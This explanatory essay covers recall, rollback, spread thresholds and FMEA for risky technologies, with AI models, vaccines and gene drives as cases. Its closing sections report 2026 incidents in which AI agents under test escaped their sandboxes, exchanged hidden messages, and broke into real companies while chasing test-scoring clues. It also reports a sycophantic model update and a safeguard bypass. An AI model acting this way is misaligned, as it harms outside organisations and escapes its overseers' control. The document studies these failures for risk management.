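# Risk management for technologies whose errors are irreversible, spread quickly or can be misused

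## What quality control and product recall do, and what they assume

Quality control is the inspection, sampling and process checking by which a manufacturer tries to find faults in a product before releasing it. Product recall is the retrieval, repair or disabling of a product that users already have. Together they are the usual way to manage goods that might hurt someone, and they work fairly well for heaters, toys and car parts. They work badly, or not at all, when nobody can undo the harm, when the product copies itself or anyone can copy it, or when some people want the product because it is dangerous. Engineered organisms and AI models can have all three of these properties, and some vaccines and ordinary software have one or two.

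### The cycle, with a heater

From October 2020 to January 2021, Home Easy, a New Jersey importer, sold a small electric heater for about $23. Its power switch could spark. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *Home Easy Recalls Geek Heat Personal Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* (2022), the recall covered about 3,000 heaters. The company had received three reports of the switch causing a fire, and none of injury or property damage.

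The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a general law on consumer product safety, gives manufacturers duties that follow the cycle almost step by step, though it did not govern a heater on sale in America. Before a product goes on sale, the maker first analyses the risks of the design and records the solutions adopted and any test results. At this stage, an engineer should ask what the heater's switch does after a few thousand flips under load. During production, a maker of goods in series needs procedures that keep every unit as safe as the design, such as inspecting parts and pulling samples off the line (a small sample will usually miss a fault that shows up once in a thousand units). Each heater also carries a type, batch or serial number, without which the firm could not later tell the bad heaters from the good ones.

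After release, customers do much of the work of finding faults. The maker must give them a way to complain, investigate what they report, and keep a register. Once it has reason to believe the product is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities. If it knows how many units are still in circulation in each country, it must report that too.

CPSC's *Recall Checklist* lists the firm's next steps. The firm reports to the regulator, stops production, identifies the affected date codes and model numbers, isolates its stock, tells shops to stop selling, and tracks down shipments still in transit. It chooses a remedy (refund, repair or replacement) and tests any repair before offering it. It also redesigns the product, tightens its quality control and changes the serial numbers so that people can tell corrected heaters from old ones. The recall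 thus leads back to the design check that began the cycle.

Home Easy chose to refund owners of its heaters. To get the refund, owners had to unplug the heater, cut the cord, mark it "defective" and email a photograph of the cut cord. They did not have to return the heater, because the company only needed it to be unusable.

The key measure of a recall is the response delay, which is the time from first exposure to an effective stop. It includes the time to detect the fault, decide what to do and act, and detection is the slow part. Home Easy used a CPSC scheme called Fast Track, under which a firm stops sales at once and must be ready to start a consumer recall within 20 working days of its first report to the regulator. Because that period starts at the report, Fast Track shortens only the end of the response delay. Home Easy's recall came in February 2022, a year after the last sale. In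 a larger case, *Vornado Air Recalls SRTH Small Room Tower Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* (CPSC, 2026) describes the June 2026 recall of about 255,000 heaters whose fan blade could come off its shaft. Eagle San Antonio's *Recall alert* gives August 2013 as the start of sales, so the delay was at most nearly thirteen years, though it may have been shorter if the fault entered with a later batch.

### Recall, withdrawal and rollback

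The European Union regulation distinguishes a recall, which aims to get back a product that consumers already have, from a withdrawal, which aims to keep a product still in the supply chain from reaching them. Clearing the heaters off a shop's shelves is a withdrawal, while getting back the one under somebody's desk is a recall. Withdrawal is much easier because a firm knows its retailers better than it knows its customers, but it does nothing about the units already sold.

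American usage is looser. CPSC's *Recall Handbook* explains that the regulator's staff call corrective actions in general "recalls" because the public and the media respond to the word. These actions can include a public notice of the hazard, so an American recall may retrieve very little. The useful meaning lies between the two and covers retrieving, repairing or disabling what users have, for example by cutting a product's cord, but not putting up a warning poster alone.

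Users of a faulty AI system may have nothing to send back. The draft of the EU's AI Act defined recall only as return to the provider, but the final wording, in *Article 3*, also includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. The broader definition is sensible because the purpose of a recall is to stop people using the faulty system, temporarily or permanently, however the supplier does it.

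Whether a supplier can recall a model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and users reach it over a network, so the supplier can withdraw and recall it at once by shutting off access. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, copy and alter. Its supplier can withdraw it by taking down the download page, but every copy already downloaded will keep working.

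In a rollback, a supplier replaces a faulty version of software or a model with an earlier one on systems it controls. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollback on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). All free users were back on the earlier version by 29 April, with paying users to follow, according to a post by the company's chief executive reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

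Three days to a remedy is very fast compared with heater recalls, but it is less reassuring given that ChatGPT has 500 million active users, according to Neowin. The central control that allows a fast rollback also lets a bad release reach users quickly. Tuesday's rollback restored only the software. It could not reverse the decision of anyone who had quit a job or stopped a treatment that weekend because of the model's encouragement.

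### What the cycle takes for granted

The heater's story ended well because several things were true of heaters that nobody had to think about.

The fault was an accident. Neither Home Easy nor its customers wanted sparks, so everyone had a reason to cooperate once the fault became public. Tests could also reproduce ordinary use, because a switch behaves much the same in a laboratory as in a bedroom. The EU regulation depends on this similarity, because its standard is safety under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The danger to the public began only with release, since a prototype that catches fire during testing endangers only the laboratory and perhaps its neighbours.

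Harm could grow no faster than sales. The expected number of fires is roughly the number of heaters in use, times the chance of a fire per heater per month, times the number of months until owners stop using them. A year's delay therefore leads to twelve times as many fires as a month's delay, which is bad but proportionate. Because heaters don't multiply on their own, a stop-sale order permanently stops the number in use from growing.

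The units could also be found, in principle, because they had a model number on the underside and Home Easy was contacting all the purchasers it knew of. A recall rarely reaches every unit, but each one it does reach reduces the number still in use.

Quality control and recall also assume that early victims will be few and that money can more or less compensate them. The firm learns of a fault through complaints from people the fault has already affected. Three heater fires without an injury are an acceptable way to find a fault, but a death would not be. No refund can reverse a death, so even a heater can do irreversible harm. Societies accept this because the number of victims stays small and because proving every toaster harmless before sale would cost more than people will pay.

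None of this has to hold perfectly, and product law already bends a little. Under the EU regulation an assessor must consider, where the nature of the product calls for it, protection against malicious third parties and any ability of the product to learn or evolve. The same regulation leaves medicines, living plants and animals, and genetically modified organisms to other laws. (It leaves out food and antiques as well, so one should not read a theory into the list.)

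### Three properties that break it

A recall cannot undo irreversible harm. Where the possible harm is also large, waiting for complaints is not an acceptable way to find faults, because the first complaint may come after a catastrophe. The public can also be exposed before anyone has decided to release anything, for example if a dangerous microbe escapes from the laboratory that is developing it.

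When a technology spreads by being copied, the number of copies to recall can grow exponentially with the delay in responding. If 3,000 copies double every week, there will be 3,000 × 2¹⁰, or about three million, after ten weeks, which would be a quick response compared with either heater recall. The growth of an organism or a self-copying program depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new copies or infections that each existing one produces. While that number stays above one, the total tends to keep growing even after the supplier stops supplying. The supplier also has no list of purchasers for tracing the new copies.

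Misuse is the deliberate harmful use of a product that works as designed, so inspection has no fault to find. Testing under ordinary use reveals little about how someone might use the product to cause the most harm, and a person who wants the hazard is the least likely to answer a recall notice. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, but it does not identify what a determined adversary will try.

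People often use "irreversible" to mean either irreversible harm, which is an injury nobody can repair, or irrevocable release, which means the supplier can no longer retrieve or disable the product. Each can occur without the other. A manufacturer can recall a drug that damages hearing, but the patients it has deafened stay deaf. Nobody can recall a leaked password file after a few hours, but the account holders can make it worthless by changing their passwords. The worst case is a product with both properties. The two problems have different remedies. The main tools against irreversible harm are prevention and early detection, because even a perfect recall system helps only people who have not yet been hurt. Against irrevocable release, the supplier can keep control of the copies or make sure that a cure exists before distributing them.

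### Hoque's argument, and where it goes too far

In *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* (Fast Company, March 2026), the business author Faisal Hoque uses these three properties to argue against comparing AI with medicines. US senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed drug regulation as a model for overseeing AI, and Hoque thinks many companies already follow the same pattern internally, with formal reviews between project stages, tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

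Hoque argues that drug regulation works because of conditions that AI lacks. Bringing a new drug to market costs $1.1 billion on average, by the figure he cites, so regulators have few firms to watch. Drugs are physical products, which gives regulators places to put checkpoints. They also take years to develop, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shipped two major releases within ten weeks. Hoque writes that testing and review "catch real errors" and that a firm is better off with them than with nothing. But he argues that they create a false sense of coverage, because they manage product defects while the dangers of AI come from irreversibility, proliferation and misuse.

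That complaint is correct but limited, and he gives too little weight to the concession in it. A model can have ordinary defects as well as extraordinary dangers, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update was a very ordinary defect. He also argues from the nature of the risk, without counting how often checks have failed, and his essay leads up to a risk-management framework of his own.

The claim in the title is too broad. A recall prevents further injuries, and the supplier of a hosted model can do that very fast. Hoque writes that one cannot issue a recall once the damage is done, but no recall, including that of the heaters, repairs past damage. Three years earlier, Hilary Sutcliffe's *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (2023) had called for an "immediate product recall" of the models.

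In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the company launched them on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time, according to a company statement quoted in Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an added filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If the weights had been public, the order could only have stopped further downloads.

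Hoque points out that even a hosted model can be imitated through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories used 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Switching off a hosted model has no effect on models already trained this way, or on exploit code that users have already saved. But distillation takes time and effort, and the result is only an approximation, so a hosted release is still much easier to revoke than an open one.

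A supplier that can switch off a product may not do so voluntarily. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic acted only after a government order, and it argued afterwards that withdrawing a model over every isolated bypass would make it extremely difficult for any company to release a frontier model.

The person in charge of such a product has to answer narrower questions than whether recall is possible for AI, vaccines or engineered organisms in general. They need to judge whether anyone could still undo a particular error by the time someone noticed it, what has to stay contained during development, and how far a clean test result can be trusted. They also need to consider who would want to misuse the product and what it would add to what those people can already do. They then have to decide whether to release it, how many people to start with, what sign of trouble should stop the release from expanding,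 who has the authority to recall the product, and what to prepare in advance in case a recall no longer helps.

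## Judging whether an error could still be undone once found

David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, described a dilemma of control. A technology is easiest to change before many people use it, but at that stage nobody knows enough about the harm to justify stepping in. By the time the harm is plain, control "has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, which was largely about how to live with it.

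Part of his answer was to prefer technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can discover and fix a mistake quickly, and the mistake costs little more than the right choice would have. Cheap heaters come close to this standard. If a product does not come close, its manager should find out how far short it falls before choosing safeguards, because a firm that starts from the safeguards it already has will probably conclude that they are adequate.

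Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objected that staying able to correct mistakes is expensive because it requires monitoring and quick response. That objection is fair, and it is another reason to screen errors first, so that the money goes to those that would otherwise be permanent.

### Five questions, in order

The screening covers one possible error at a time, because some errors with a vaccine can be undone and others can't. If a batch is too weak to protect anybody, a clinic can give everyone another dose, provided it finds out before they catch the disease. But another dose doesn't help if the batch contains live virus that the factory meant to kill.

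1. Can anyone repair the harm? The test is whether someone can put the worst-affected person or place back as it was, so compensation doesn't count. The risk researchers Klinke and Renn include irreversibility among their criteria for judging risks, and they count replanting a forest or cleaning polluted water as restoration. (This is a generous standard, since a forest takes decades to grow back.)
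2. Can the supplier retrieve or disable the product? The answer should name a method, such as a register of buyers or a remote switch, and someone should have tried it. It should also cover what the product leaves behind, such as text that a chatbot's users have saved.
3. How fast does it spread? If the number in use grows only with sales, the manager needs the daily sales rate. If existing copies produce new ones, the manager needs the doubling time and the reproduction number.
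4. How long is the response delay? A fault that takes two years to hurt anyone has a delay of at least two years, unless tests find it first. Deciding can be slow too. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct control. The time that similar cases took is a better guide than the time the emergency plan allows.
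5. Who could misuse it? Someone who wants the hazard may hide the harm, keep a copy and pass others on, so the answer can spoil the answers about retrieval, spread and delay. How likely anyone is to try is a separate and harder matter.

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because the manager can usually stop after the first if repair is cheap and complete. Ordinary quality control and recall are then enough, unless the product is so widespread that nobody could pay for all the repairs. If nobody can repair the harm but the supplier can retrieve every unit, the number of people hurt depends largely on how quickly the response comes. If nobody can retrieve the product either, most of the effort has to come before release.

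### How many people an error reaches before the stop

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 faulty units a day. The number of people exposed is the daily rate times the number of days before sales stop, so it is 30,000 if the firm stops after 30 days and 15,000 if it stops after 15. Vornado's tower heaters roughly fit this pattern. If the company sold them at a steady rate, each year of delay put about 20,000 more into people's homes.

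Now suppose that 1,000 copies exist at the start and that the number doubles every 5 days. A delay of 30 days has room for 30 / 5 = 6 doublings. The exposure at the moment of stopping is therefore:

starting number × 2^(delay / doubling time) = 1,000 × 2⁶ = 64,000

A 15-day delay allows three doublings, which gives 8,000. Halving the delay here cuts the exposure by seven-eighths, whereas with steady sales it would only halve it.

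| Response delay | Steady sales of 1,000 a day | 1,000 copies doubling every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 15 days | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 64,000 |
| 45 days | 45,000 | 512,000 |
| 60 days | 60,000 | 4,096,000 |

For about the first three weeks, the doubling product looks like the smaller problem. It overtakes the product with steady sales around day 22, and by day 30 one more day of delay exposes another 9,500 people, compared with 1,000 for the steady product. A manager who judges urgency by the current count will focus on the wrong product for most of the period when acting would have taken little effort.

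Solving the formula for the delay gives the longest delay that a given limit allows. If the limit is 10,000 people, the firm with steady sales has 10 days, and the firm with the doubling product has 5 × log₂(10), or nearly 17. Raising the limit to 20,000 gives the first firm another 10 days and the second only 5. Because only the ratio of delay to doubling time matters, slowing the spread helps as much as responding faster. If the number doubled every 10 days instead of every 5, a 30-day delay would again end with 8,000 people exposed.

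Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, can leave very little time for containment. In 2001 the Code-Red worm infected hundreds of thousands of machines, and *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, studied what it would take to contain such an outbreak. *Reaction times*, a set of slides from CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, gives figures for a worm that probes ten addresses a second. To hold it to 10% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, networks would have to react within 25 minutes if they blocked the addresses of infected machines, or within three hours if they blocked any message carrying the worm's code. Blocking by address has to be faster because every newly infected machine adds another address to block.

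CAIDA counted the time needed to detect the worm, inform the participating networks and switch on the blocking, which is close to how a recall manager would measure response delay. It considered 24 hours a reasonable estimate for a wide-scale human response. That would be far too late, so the first response would have to be automatic.

Doubling eventually stops because the product runs out of new people or machines to reach. In *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) calculate that, in the simplest model, a disease with a reproduction number of 2 eventually infects about 80% of the population if nobody intervenes. The formula therefore overstates exposure late in an outbreak. Vegvari and colleagues also note that early growth is typically faster than a fixed average time between infections would suggest, so the formula can understate exposure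 early on, when the decision matters most.

### How much of a product a recall must reach

A heater recall prevents fires roughly in proportion to its reach, so if owners disable half of the heaters, they prevent about half of the remaining fires. If a product copies itself, a recall must reach a certain share of the copies to end the spread. Below that threshold, it only slows the spread.

The threshold follows from the reproduction number, R. Let c be the completion rate, the share of copies that the recall removes. If the recall removes them before they have produced anything, only the remaining share, 1 − c, goes on to produce new copies. Each generation is then R × (1 − c) times as large as the one before. The spread dies out only if that number is below 1:

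R × (1 − c) < 1, and therefore c > 1 − 1/R

The recall must remove more than a third of the copies if R is 1.5, more than half if R is 2, more than two-thirds if R is 3, and more than 90% if R is 10. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of a population they need to vaccinate. Vegvari and colleagues put that share at 67% for COVID-19, taking R as about 3. Recalls of ordinary goods often remove a smaller share than that.

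Near the threshold, a few percentage points in the completion rate can determine whether the number of copies grows or shrinks. With R at 3, a completion rate of 60% leaves an effective R of 1.2, so the number of copies grows about sixfold over ten generations. A rate of 70% leaves an effective R of 0.9, so the number falls to about a third of its starting value over the same period.

A recall that only just clears the threshold still allows many more copies to be made. With an effective R of 0.9, each existing copy leads to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or nine further copies in total. If the recall began with 64,000 copies, another 576,000 would appear. A completion rate of 90% would cut that to about 27,000.

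The derivation's most fragile assumption is that the recall reaches each copy before it multiplies. If a copy has already produced a fraction f of its eventual offspring when the recall reaches it, removing it prevents only the rest, and the threshold rises to (1 − 1/R) / (1 − f). With R at 3 and f at a quarter, the recall must reach 89% of copies. With f at a third, it must reach every copy. With f above a third, no recall can end the spread, because the average copy produces more than one new copy before the recall reaches it.

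Contact tracing, in which health workers find and isolate the people an infected person may have infected, is the closest equivalent to recalling a virus. The systematic review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* includes a British model based on a survey of 5,802 people's social encounters. In the model, R falls from 3 to below 1 once tracers reach 71% of contacts, close to the simple threshold of 67%. This result depends on the assumption that tracers reach each traced contact before that person infects anyone else.

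Relaxing this assumption makes the results much worse. In a model described in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, with R above 2.5, tracing and isolation stopped transmission only when less than 1% of it happened before symptoms began.

Hidden copies cause the same problem. If R is 3 and hidden copies produce more than a third of all new ones, removing every visible copy still leaves R above 1. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* concludes that isolating only the visibly ill cannot control an outbreak when R is high and people with few symptoms cause many of the infections. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* reports that tracing and quarantine worked against smallpox and SARS but failed in the British foot-and-mouth epidemic. Recall is unlikely to work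 for a self-copying product whose copies show no symptoms, such as malware that runs unnoticed, even if R is modest.

The other large assumption is even mixing, which means that every copy is equally likely to produce new ones and that the recall reaches a representative sample of the copies. If R averages 3 but a tenth of the copies produce 80% of the new ones, a recall that removes only that tenth brings R down to 0.6 and ends the spread. A recall that removes the other nine-tenths has a completion rate of 90% but leaves R at 2.4. The completion rate alone is a bad measure of success, particularly if the most active distributors are also the people who ignore recall notices.

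Real populations depart from even mixing by about this much. In one model that Vegvari and colleagues cite, which allows for age and for differences in how many people each person meets, 43% of people must be immune to COVID-19, almost a third less than under even mixing. They also warn that when spread depends on physical distance, standard methods can estimate R at close to 1 even if control would require a large cut in transmission. A manager who put an estimate of 1.1 into the formula would aim for a completion rate of 9% but might need one many times higher.

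When R really is just above 1, a partial recall can help a lot. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* models a human outbreak of bird flu with an R of 1.1, in which 40% of infections cause no symptoms and tracers find 40% of contacts. Tracing and self-isolation cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10, and the largest from 5,705 to below 1,000.

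Someone who deletes a file can download it again, whereas someone who recovers from an infection usually has some immunity. The threshold therefore holds only if removed copies are not replaced.

### Why a standard risk score misranks permanent harm

Many firms already have a procedure for deciding which faults to deal with first, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). ASQ, an American quality association, traces the method to the US military in the 1940s (*FMEA*). AIAG (2019), the American car industry's standards group, calls it the most commonly used risk analysis method in that industry.

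A team lists the ways each function of the product could fail, then works out the effects and causes of each failure. It gives every failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how hard the fault is to find, with 10 meaning the firm would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, or RPN, between 1 and 1,000. The team starts with the highest numbers and works down until it runs out of time or money.

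Suppose a team is analysing a heater. The switch might spark and start a fire, which the team scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection. The thermostat might drift and leave the room chilly, which the team scores 4, 5 and 4 respectively.

- Sparking switch: 10 × 2 × 3 = 60
- Drifting thermostat: 4 × 5 × 4 = 80

The team should deal with the thermostat first, by this method, although only the switch can kill anyone.

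The immediate cause is that multiplication gives all three scores equal weight, so a low detection score can cancel a high severity score. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) gives an even starker example, in which a threat to life with excellent detection (10, 6 and 2) and a barely noticeable fault with no useful detection (2, 6 and 10) both come to 120.

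Another objection is that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank faults without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is not necessarily two and a half times as bad as a 4. A team could just as well label its worst category 20, which would keep the severities in the same order but raise the sparking switch's RPN to 120 and put it first. The ranking is therefore not much use, because it depends on the choice of labels. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) makes this objection to FMEA, and PTCOG (2026), a particle radiotherapy group, concedes that it applies to a report in which the group used RPNs.

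For irreversible harm, the detection score is the worst part of FMEA. A low score is reassuring only if someone finds the fault in time to act, which in FMEA usually means before the product leaves the factory. Rockwell Automation's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* defines detection as how likely the maker is to identify the failure before it reaches the customer. In a correction to its handbook, AIAG (2020) ties one of the scores to a test done early enough for the maker to modify its production tools before release for production. The penalty for finding a fault late is mostly financial. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from VDA QMC, the German car industry's quality centre, describes it as expensive rework and corrective action.

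These assumptions are sensible for a gearbox but fail for a virus that has escaped containment or a model that strangers have downloaded, because even an excellent alarm may come too late for anyone to act. The multiplication also leaves out the number of people affected and the speed of spread. Danger to a single driver can already receive the maximum severity score of 10, so danger to a million people cannot score any higher.

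AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, dropped the RPN from their joint handbook in 2019. They replaced it with action priority, a table that rates each of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores as High, Medium or Low. In *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a presentation for AIAG, Gray (2019) explained that the table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and least to detection. If the rating is High, the team must act or write down why the existing controls are enough. SAE International, an engineering standards body, had already played down RPN thresholds in its 2009 standard and added action priority to the next version (SAE International, 2021).

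Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of scores. Acting only on RPNs of 100 or more would have missed 249 of the 3,199 combinations that the new table rates High, and would have flagged 625 that it rates Low. The proportions in a real factory could differ a good deal, because real faults don't occur at random.

The new table correctly rates the threat to life in Barsalou's pair High and the trivial fault Low. But it rates the heater's sparking switch and drifting thermostat both Low, because a severity of 10 with an occurrence of 2 becomes High only when detection is 7 or worse. An occurrence score of 1 always gives Low, even with the worst possible scores for severity and detection. That may be tolerable for a car part with decades of failure records, but for a new product that copies itself, the occurrence score is largely a guess and a single failure may be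 enough to cause irreversible harm.

The 2019 handbook has something closer to the response delay in its supplement on monitoring and system response. The supplement covers mechatronic systems (machines that combine mechanical parts with electronics) and replaces the detection score with a monitoring score. But it is an aid to designing cars, and it does not address products that the maker can no longer reach.

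A team can still use FMEA on such a product if it changes how it scores detection. If a fault would be found too late to undo the harm, its detection score should be 10, however good the alarm is. A lethal fault scored 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 10 for detection has an RPN of 200 and an action priority of High. The team should take faults whose harm is both permanent and able to spread off the ranked list and decide on each one separately, because an optimistic occurrence score would otherwise return them to the bottom.

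### Five products screened

The same questions have very different answers for an airbag inflator (the gas generator that fills the bag), a hosted model, an open-weight model, a live vaccine virus and a gene drive. A live vaccine contains a weakened virus that still multiplies. The virus in the oral polio vaccine can spread to people nearby and, where too few people are immune, occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. A gene drive is a genetic element that offspring inherit more than the usual half the time, so it can spread through a wild population from a few released animals.

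A bursting airbag inflator can kill a driver, but garages can replace the inflators that have not yet burst. The two AI models can have the same weights and flaw, and differ mainly in whether the supplier can still reach the copies. Health workers cannot take back the vaccine virus, but they can lower its R by vaccinating people nearby, because R depends on how many of those people are immune. A gene drive built to spread widely has an R above 1 by design, so a faulty one may spread as well as a good one.

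| Product and error | Can anyone repair the harm? | Can the supplier retrieve the product? | How does it spread? | How long is the response delay? | Who could misuse it? | Where the effort should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag inflator that bursts as its propellant ages | No, for people it kills or maims | Yes, car by car, through registration records | Only with sales | Years, because the propellant has to age first | Hardly anyone | Tests on aged parts, then a recall with a high completion rate |
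| Hosted model that helps users do serious damage | Sometimes; not after a death | Yes, by shutting off access, though saved outputs and imitations remain | With new users; the model does not copy itself | Hours or days once someone notices; longer if users hide the misuse | Anyone with an account who gets past the safeguards | Monitoring, and a shut-off that staff have practised |
| Open-weight model with the same flaw | Sometimes; not after a death | No, once people have downloaded it | By download, then by re-uploads and altered versions | No full stop is possible for copies already out | Anyone with suitable hardware, who can also strip out the safeguards | The decision to release |
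| Live vaccine virus that regains virulence | No, for people it paralyses or kills | Unused doses yes, the circulating virus no | From person to person, with R depending on local immunity | Weeks or months, because many infections cause no symptoms | A few people with laboratory skills | Surveillance, and vaccination of the people around an outbreak |
| Gene drive that damages an ecosystem | Possibly not, if a species disappears | No, apart from animals still in the laboratory | By inheritance, from a small release | Many generations of the animal, plus the time to notice ecological change | A few people who can engineer and breed the animal | Containment, and limits on spread built in before release |

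## Preventing harm during development and testing

A gene drive can do damage before anyone has decided to use it, because animals that carry it may escape from the building where a team is breeding them. A virus under study can escape similarly, as several AI agents (AI systems that use tools and work through a task over many steps) did in 2026. A check at release can keep an unsafe product off the market, but it doesn't protect people the product reaches while its makers are still building or testing it.

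The chance of an escape grows with the number of laboratories and the years they work. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance each year of letting an organism out, and 50 laboratories work on it for ten years. That makes 500 laboratory-years, and the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. This figure is only an illustration, because real laboratories are not equally careful. A committee that first meets in year ten to decide on release is too late to reduce the risk from the earlier years.

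Tests can also be more dangerous than ordinary use. Testers often remove a product's protections to find out the worst it can do, so the most hazardous version may exist only in the laboratory.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, partly addresses harm before release. It requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches the "High" capability threshold. Once a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By then, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems.

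### Escapes from laboratories and a field trial

In August 1978, less than a year after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker fell ill with the disease in Birmingham, England. She was a photographer at the university's medical school and worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She died the next month, and her mother caught the disease but survived. A government inquiry traced the virus to the laboratory and concluded that it had probably travelled through a service duct, though nobody has proved the route. A few months before Parker fell ill, World Health Organization inspectors had found the laboratory below their standards. It was due to close at the end of the year, and its head was hurrying to finish his research. The outbreak went no further, largely because health workers had a vaccine and found Parker's contacts quickly.

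SARS, a severe lung disease, infected laboratory workers in three places within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. In Singapore, a student working on West Nile virus caught SARS from a sample without knowing it was contaminated. In Taiwan, a researcher in a maximum-containment laboratory caught it while cleaning up a spill without full precautions. In Beijing, researchers took virus they believed to be dead out of high containment and worked on it in an ordinary laboratory. The treatment meant to kill it was unreliable, and nobody had checked it properly. The outbreak infected nine people, including a nurse, and killed one researcher's mother.

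In 1995, Australian government scientists were testing a virus to control wild rabbits. They ran the field trial in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia, but by October the virus had reached the mainland, probably on flying insects, which the fences and the sea could not contain as they had the rabbits. The virus then spread across the country, and in 1996 the authorities approved deliberate releases. Many farmers were pleased, but the virus had escaped before the trial could inform the decision on whether to release it.

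In 1977, an H1N1 influenza strain that had been missing for about 20 years reappeared in China and the Soviet Union. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950. A virus that had circulated among people since then should have changed, so most researchers suspect that it had been kept in a freezer. It could have escaped in a laboratory accident or come from a trial of a live vaccine that still caused disease. No one has established which, so anyone estimating how often laboratories leak should leave it out or count it separately.

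### AI agents that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to block access to the internet and to other agents. However, the agents could install software from a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. Agents exploited flaws in this service, including some previously unknown ones, to exchange messages and escape their sandboxes.

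Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 54 days later. One internal team had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet in late May, but the people who handled a later outage of the shared service did not understand what that meant. They closed the holes they knew of, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. Agents found a new way out by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding, and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

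Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI received a security alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events a day later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and found they had already been revoked.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored. A hazard assessment that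 looked only for malicious goals would have missed this risk, because the agents were trying to get a better test score.

The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. The public therefore has little information about the missed warnings beyond OpenAI's account. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months.

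Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three occasions on which a Claude model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside company that runs evaluations for Anthropic. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic found the incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. It began its review on 23 July, about three months after the first breach, and suspended all cyber evaluations that day. It had found all three cases by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July.

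The models had mistakenly treated their targets as part of a simulation. If nobody notices that a test is connected to the real world, an agent can affect real systems without deliberately breaking out of the test.

*Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three breaches when it searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer would expect about 21 breaches in a million such runs. The rate will vary with the model and the test, but a failure too rare to appear in a few hundred trial runs can still happen repeatedly at this scale.

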